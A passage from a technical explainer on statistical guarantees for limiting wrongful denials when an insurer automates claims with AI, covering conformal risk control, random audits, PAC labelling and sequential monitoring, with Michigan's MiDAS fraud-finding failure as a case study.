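Wang and Simeone's experiments are better evidence. One of them tested an older system that returns a list of possible answers, using 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google and simulated delays. The loss measured how much the best answer on the list differed from the correct one. The system could follow up only a few outstanding questions at a time, so it chose them at random and gave extra weight to the outcomes it received. Across this and three other tasks, the average loss came close to the target, and got there faster when the system could follow up more cases. None of these experiments tested a limit as small as 0.05%.

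Kotte also proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the cases it answers, it can't guarantee that the error rate among its answers will always stay within a limit under arbitrary shift, unless it never answers. An opponent can wait until the system starts answering and then supply cases it gets wrong. A harm budget avoids this problem because it permits some errors before automation stops. A different monitor, which also received the outcomes of declined cases, kept the error rate within the limit in all 16 transfers. Where the limit was attainable, it answered 65% to 97% of cases. The insurer has these outcomes for the claims it refers, because reviewers decide them, but it must pay to label the automated ones.

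### Recalibrating as labels arrive

An insurer that collects new labels all year will want to recalculate its threshold, perhaps every month. Each recalculation is another chance for a lucky sample to set the threshold too high. The earlier rule that permits four calibration errors gives 95% confidence in a single threshold, but not in all twelve monthly thresholds together.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, solve this problem with a larger safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence keeps the expected loss at or below α, however often the deployer recalculates. The average calibration loss must be at most α minus a margin. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of at most one half, the margin is

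1.44 × √(α(1 − α)h/n), where h = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/m)) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here n is the current number of labels, and m is the number at which the deployer first sets a threshold. The log₂ term accounts for the repeated recalculations and grows very slowly. Hultberg and colleagues prove that a margin that shrank faster would eventually fail.

The table shows the effect on the insurer if it starts with 20,000 labels and sets δ to 5%. The last two columns describe the anytime-valid rule for a year of a million claims, again with an AUROC of 0.9.

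| Labelled claims | Errors CRC permits | Errors the anytime-valid rule permits | Expected total | Claims automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 49 | 25 | 260 | 440,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 499 | 413 | 414 | 530,000 |

At first, the stronger guarantee costs the insurer nearly half of its automation, but most of the loss disappears as labels accumulate.

The proof assumes either that all claims come independently from one unchanging source or that the deployer knows the importance weights describing any shift in the claims. The method therefore protects against bad luck in repeated calibration but not against changes such as a new drug or an unannounced rule. The newly labeled claims must also be representative of all claims. Reviewers already label the claims referred to them, but if an insurer added only those, its calibration set would overrepresent claims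 that its AI flagged as risky.

### When the decisions change the cases

Automation can itself cause the shift, as when clinics switch to a billing code that the AI approves quickly. If the AI then denies some valid claims because the code doesn't match the treatment, the insurer's own policy will have increased wrongful denials. The limits for stopping at 500 and for adaptive conformal inference still hold, because they apply to any sequence of claims. But both methods react only after people have been harmed, and both work only if the insurer detects every error.

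Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, instead try to anticipate the reaction. Their method starts with a threshold that is certain to be safe, such as one that sends every claim to a person, and automates more in stages. At each stage, the deployer collects a fresh labelled sample of the cases that arrive under the current threshold. It may then loosen the threshold as long as

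observed loss at the new threshold + margin for chance + τ × change in threshold ≤ α.

The third term allows for people's reactions. The method assumes that these reactions change the distribution of losses by at most a fixed amount for each unit of change in the threshold, and τ must be at least that amount. If both conditions hold, with high probability every threshold used keeps the expected loss at or below α, and the final one isn't much stricter than necessary.

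Suppose the insurer automates 20% of claims and is considering 30%. From a fresh sample, it estimates a loss of 0.0001 at the new threshold, with a margin for chance of 0.0002. If τ is 0.001, the allowance for reactions is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The sum is 0.0004, so the insurer may go ahead. If τ is 0.003, the sum is 0.0006, and it must take a smaller step. The decision therefore depends on τ, which the insurer can only guess before it sees how clinics react.

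Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk of default by up to 0.3 when this would get them approved automatically. The limit on the average loss was 0.3, and each stage used 2,000 fresh cases. The method stayed within the limit when τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values. They could check how large τ needed to be because they had programmed the applicants' behaviour. They estimated the sensitivity in this simulation at no more than 1.38. With a τ of 1.38 and a limit of 0.0005, the insurer could increase its automated share by at most about 0.04 percentage points at a time.

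A deployer also causes a shift when it changes its own system's behavior, for example by updating the AI. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. The deployer has an old version that it knows to be safe and a new version that it hopes is better. For every action, it caps the ratio of the new version's probability of taking that action to the old version's. It sets the cap using past cases from the old version, weighting the loss in each case by this ratio. Because of the cap, the new version can't deny a type of claim that the old version would never have denied.

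The guarantee keeps the expected loss within the chosen limit, even though loosening the cap doesn't always increase the loss. Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on answering medical questions, choosing which data to label, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule experiments, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

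The insurer could use this method to introduce a new AI gradually, but not to deal with clinics that change their billing, because Prinster and colleagues assume that only the system's own actions change, not its environment. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to keep the risk within the limit with high probability in each round, instead of only on average. They too assume that the distribution of incoming cases stays the same, and they require a fallback that the deployer already knows is safe. Their guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, so it gives an insurer no firm protection in the first months after an update, when the insurer knows least about the new AI.

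## Checking a random sample of live decisions

Stopping rules and adaptive thresholds limit total harm only if the insurer discovers its errors. Many organisations rely on complaints and appeals to find errors, but most victims never appeal. The insurer could instead pick some of the AI's decisions at random and have people check them. The results would let it estimate an upper limit on the number of errors it hasn't seen, even if this year's claims look nothing like last year's.

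### What appeals missed in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had received benefits. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent people a questionnaire when their employer's records didn't match their claims. If they didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it marked them as having committed deliberate fraud. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. One woman received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

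Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
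| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | not in this review |

The review overturned 43,928 findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Only about 7% of the findings in the table went through appeals, so even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have revealed about a tenth of the known errors.

The success rate of appeals, by contrast, overstated the error rate. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. If 92% of all the findings had been wrong, there would have been about 62,000 errors, but the review and the appeals together found fewer than 49,000.

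A reversal didn't always mean the person was entitled to the money. The agency said in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they shouldn't have, but without intending fraud. In those cases the accusation and the penalty were wrong, but the demand for repayment wasn't.

People had 30 days to appeal, and the District Court noted that many learned of the finding only after the deadline. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), said the notices went to an online account he had stopped using. The agency first rejected his appeal as late and took his tax refunds, but later decided in his favour and returned the money. Lawsuits also undercount victims. The class action could include only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil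 Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

A random check of ten findings could have exposed the problem. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, the sample would have had a more than 99% chance of containing at least five errors. Instead, the automatic findings continued for almost two years. According to the District Court's later opinion in *Cahoo*, the agency's director had them switched off around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

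The people checking decisions need to do more than reapply the same rules. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings with the same decision rules as the computer, which may help explain why 44% of the cases sent to investigators were also wrong. A US Labor Department programme sets a higher standard. It draws representative samples of unemployment payments and denials (*ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition*), and investigators then verify the person's wages, reason for being unemployed and efforts to find work (ETA's *Supporting Statement B*).

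Even a careful check can't reveal some errors. To learn whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid, a lender would have to lend to a random sample of them.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose the AI has finished a year of a million claims, and the insurer wants to know whether it wrongly denied more than 500. If it did, each randomly chosen claim has a chance of more than 0.0005 of being one of those errors. The probability that n checks find no errors is then less than

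(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ.

The chance of finding no errors falls to 5% when n, the number of claims checked, is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995, or about 6,000. If the insurer checks 6,000 claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the total number of errors is at most 500.

If it finds one error, it needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion. The probability of finding at most one error is

(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ + n × 0.0005 × (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ⁻¹,

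which falls to 5% at about 9,500 checks.

The 95% confidence comes entirely from the random draw. If the insurer drew many samples from a year with more than 500 errors, it would wrongly conclude from at most 5% of them that there were 500 or fewer. This holds even if all the errors come from one new drug or one bad week, and even if the claims aren't exchangeable with past ones. But it requires that nobody who could influence the decisions knows in advance which ones will be checked.

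The insurer can reduce the work by sampling only denials, because only a denial can be a harmful error. If the AI issued 50,000 denials on its own, 500 errors would be 1% of them. The insurer would then need to check only about 300 denials instead of 6,000 claims, provided it finds no errors.

The table shows the sample sizes for different numbers of permitted errors, all at 95% confidence. The last two columns show how often an AI within the budget would pass.

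| Errors permitted in the sample | Claims to check | Or denials to check | Chance of passing with a true total of 100 | Chance of passing with a true total of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 470 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 630 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 1,050 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 34,000 | 1,700 | 99.9% | 76% |

With the smallest sample, an AI with half the permitted error rate fails the check more than three-quarters of the time. Reviewing a few hundred more denials avoids this with little extra work.

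The insurer must choose a row before it starts. If it checks 6,000 claims and extends the sample to 9,500 whenever it finds exactly one error, its chance of passing an AI that made just over 500 errors rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because an AI that fails the first check can still pass the larger one.

The checkers also have to be accurate. If they miss half of the wrongful denials they see, then finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit no lower than about 1,000 errors.

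### PAC labelling

A year-end check can detect excessive harm only after it has happened. *Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling* uses a random sample to limit the errors in a batch before any decision takes effect. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) developed it in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* for researchers who can afford expert labels for only part of a large dataset and want to use AI to label the rest.

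For a batch of m cases, the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(sum of the losses in the batch) / m ≤ α.

This limits the realised total to αm, whereas conformal risk control limits only the expected total. Candès and colleagues treat the cases and their correct answers as fixed, so the only randomness is in the choice of which cases to check. The method works as follows:

1. The AI gives every case in the batch a proposed answer and a risk score.
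2. The deployer draws cases at random, and experts decide them. It may check some kinds of case more often than others if it divides each loss by the probability of checking that case.
3. For each possible threshold u, let L(u) be the total loss from the AI's answers with scores up to u, divided by m. From the sample, the deployer calculates an upper limit on L(u) that has at most a probability δ of being too low.
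4. The deployer finds the lowest score at which this upper limit exceeds α. Experts decide all cases with that score or a higher one, and the AI's answers stand for the rest.

The deployer may try a million thresholds, so it might seem to have a million chances of being misled. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search divides δ by the number of rounds for this reason. PAC labelling doesn't need to, because L(u) can never fall as u rises:

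- Let u* be the lowest score at which the true loss, L(u*), exceeds α. If experts decide every case from u* upwards, the batch is within its limit. Any lower starting point is also safe.
- The method can fail only if it chooses a score above u*. It would then have passed over u*, so the upper limit calculated there must have been at most α.
- But the true loss at u* is above α, so that upper limit was too low. The score u* is a fixed feature of the batch, and the probability of this one mistake is at most δ.

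Suppose the insurer could hold a whole year's claims and check a random sample of 20,000. With α at 0.0005 and δ at 5%, it could permit four errors among the sampled claims below its threshold. The earlier high-probability rule also permits four errors in 20,000 claims, but it limits the average loss on future claims that resemble the old ones, whereas PAC labelling limits the actual number of errors in this batch, whatever the claims are like. With an AUROC of 0.9, the AI would decide about 440,000 claims. Experts would decide the other 560,000, plus about 9,000 sampled claims below the threshold.

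Candès and colleagues tested the method with a permitted error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, repeating each experiment 1,000 times.

| Task | AI | Error rate of the AI alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 14% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 60% |

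The method met its target on all four tasks. It saved over three times as many labels on the photographs as on misinformation, even though the AI made more errors on the photographs. The ranking of errors therefore mattered more than their number. A simpler rule, which accepted GPT-4o's answer whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10%, exceeded the 5% limit on two of the three text tasks. Combining GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and learning which model to use for each article raised the saving on political bias from 14% to 42%.

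The experiments used ResNet-152, from 2015, and GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models would probably save more labels at the same target. But a 5% error rate is a hundred times the insurer's limit and would allow 50,000 wrongful denials in a million claims. The experiments therefore give little indication of how much work the method would save at 0.05%.

When errors are rare, the method used to calculate the upper limit also matters. Candès and colleagues offer a simple formula, based on the bell curve, that adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its average. If the insurer checked 100 claims and found no errors, both numbers would be zero, so the formula would give an upper limit of zero and the AI would decide every claim. The insurer needs an exact method, like the one used to calculate the figure of 6,000.

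PAC labelling requires the deployer to hold the whole batch until the checks are complete. That delay is manageable for a researcher publishing a dataset, but patients can't wait a year for decisions on their claims. The insurer could use smaller batches, but each would need its own sample. The table shows the fewest checks that can support a claim that the budget is met, if the checks find no errors.

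| Batch | Claims in the batch | Errors permitted | Checks per batch | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1,000,000 | 500 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Month | 83,333 | 41 | 5,700 | 69,000 |
| Day | 2,740 | 1 | 2,100 | 780,000 |

With daily batches, people would have to check more than three-quarters of the claims. Checking only the AI's denials would again reduce these numbers by a factor of about 20, to roughly 39,000 a year for daily batches. But the 95% applies to each batch separately, so some batches could exceed their limits.

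The guarantee also assumes that experts are always right. At an error rate of 2%, they would add 11,200 wrongful denials that the method doesn't count.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also draws its calibration sample at random from the cases to be labelled, so the sample and the remaining cases are alike by design. It then uses conformal p-values to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted, but this doesn't limit the total number of wrong labels. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong with a limit of 5%.

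### Tests that can be read at any time

The insurer can't hold its claims for long, so it also needs a way to watch decisions as they take effect. If it ran an ordinary 5% test every month, it would have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. *Sequential tests* avoid this problem because their error probability covers the whole period, so the insurer can look at the results after every check and stop whenever it likes.

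One way to build such a test is to bet against a hypothesis, as with the e-values described earlier. *Ville's inequality* shows that if the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts.

Kotte uses this idea to certify that an error rate is below a limit α. Each checked case multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ, the size of the bet, is at most 0.5. With α at 0.0005 and the largest bet, each correct decision increases the money by 0.025%, and each error roughly halves it. The gambler needs about 12,000 correct decisions to reach $20, twice as many as with the fixed sample, plus about 2,800 more for each error found. But the insurer can keep checking after it finds an error without weakening its 95% confidence.

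*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses sequential tests to raise an alarm when a model gets worse. The alarm sounds when a calculated lower limit on the current error rate exceeds an upper limit on the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance, so a harmless change in the cases shouldn't trigger it. The method needs correct answers for current cases, which the insurer can get from its random checks.

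### How many errors occur before an alarm

The insurer already has a limit, so it can test the current error rate against its budget directly. Suppose it checks 6,000 of the AI's denials a year, or about 16 a day, which takes one reviewer. It bets $1 against the hypothesis that at most 1% of the denials are wrong. Each wrongful denial it finds triples the money, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, a loss of about 2%. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

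0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1,

so the bet is fair. The alarm sounds at $20.

The table shows the average delay if a fault begins on the day the test does and reviewers finish each check on the same day.

| Situation | Share of denials that are wrong | Checks before the alarm | Days | Wrongful denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 extra errors a year | 2% | 1,900 | 117 | 320 |
| New drug, 1,000 extra errors a year | 3% | 270 | 17 | 70 |
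| AI decides every claim | 10% | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Wrong exclusion in the policy table | 80% | 4 | less than 1 | 125 |

The smallest fault does the most harm before the alarm goes off, because it takes so long to distinguish from chance. The harm also depends heavily on which claims the insurer checks. If it spread its 6,000 checks over all claims instead of only denials, it would need about 5,200 checks to notice the errors with the new drug. That would take more than ten months, during which the AI would wrongly deny about 1,300 claims.

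This test becomes slow to detect a fault after running for a long time without one. After a year at an error rate of 1%, the gambler has typically lost almost everything and must win it all back before the alarm can sound. If patients started taking the new drug in the second year, the alarm would take more than nine months to sound.

A standard remedy, called *CUSUM*, is to reset the money to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. The insurer then gives up the 5% limit on ever having a false alarm, and it has to raise the alarm level to keep false alarms from being frequent. At a level of $6,000, they are at least 6,000 checks apart on average, or about a year. The test would detect the new drug after about 650 checks, or 40 days, by which time the AI would have made about 160 wrongful denials. An insurer that runs its monitor for years should plan on this delay rather than the 17 days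 in the table, and it must allow for these wrongful denials when deciding at what point to pause automation.

### Monitoring without correct answers

Random checks take staff time, so deployers would like to detect harmful changes without them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) proposes training a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, then using a sequential test to look for a rise in the share of cases with high estimated errors.

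The insurer could use this method to notice that hip operations, which its AI often gets wrong, had become more common. But the second model learns from old errors, so it would miss a change like the new physiotherapy rule, which doesn't change how the files look.

Simple totals can also signal a problem. MIRS News Service reported that the Michigan agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The agency could have become much better at catching fraud, or it could have been accusing innocent people. Checking a few dozen randomly chosen findings would have shown which.
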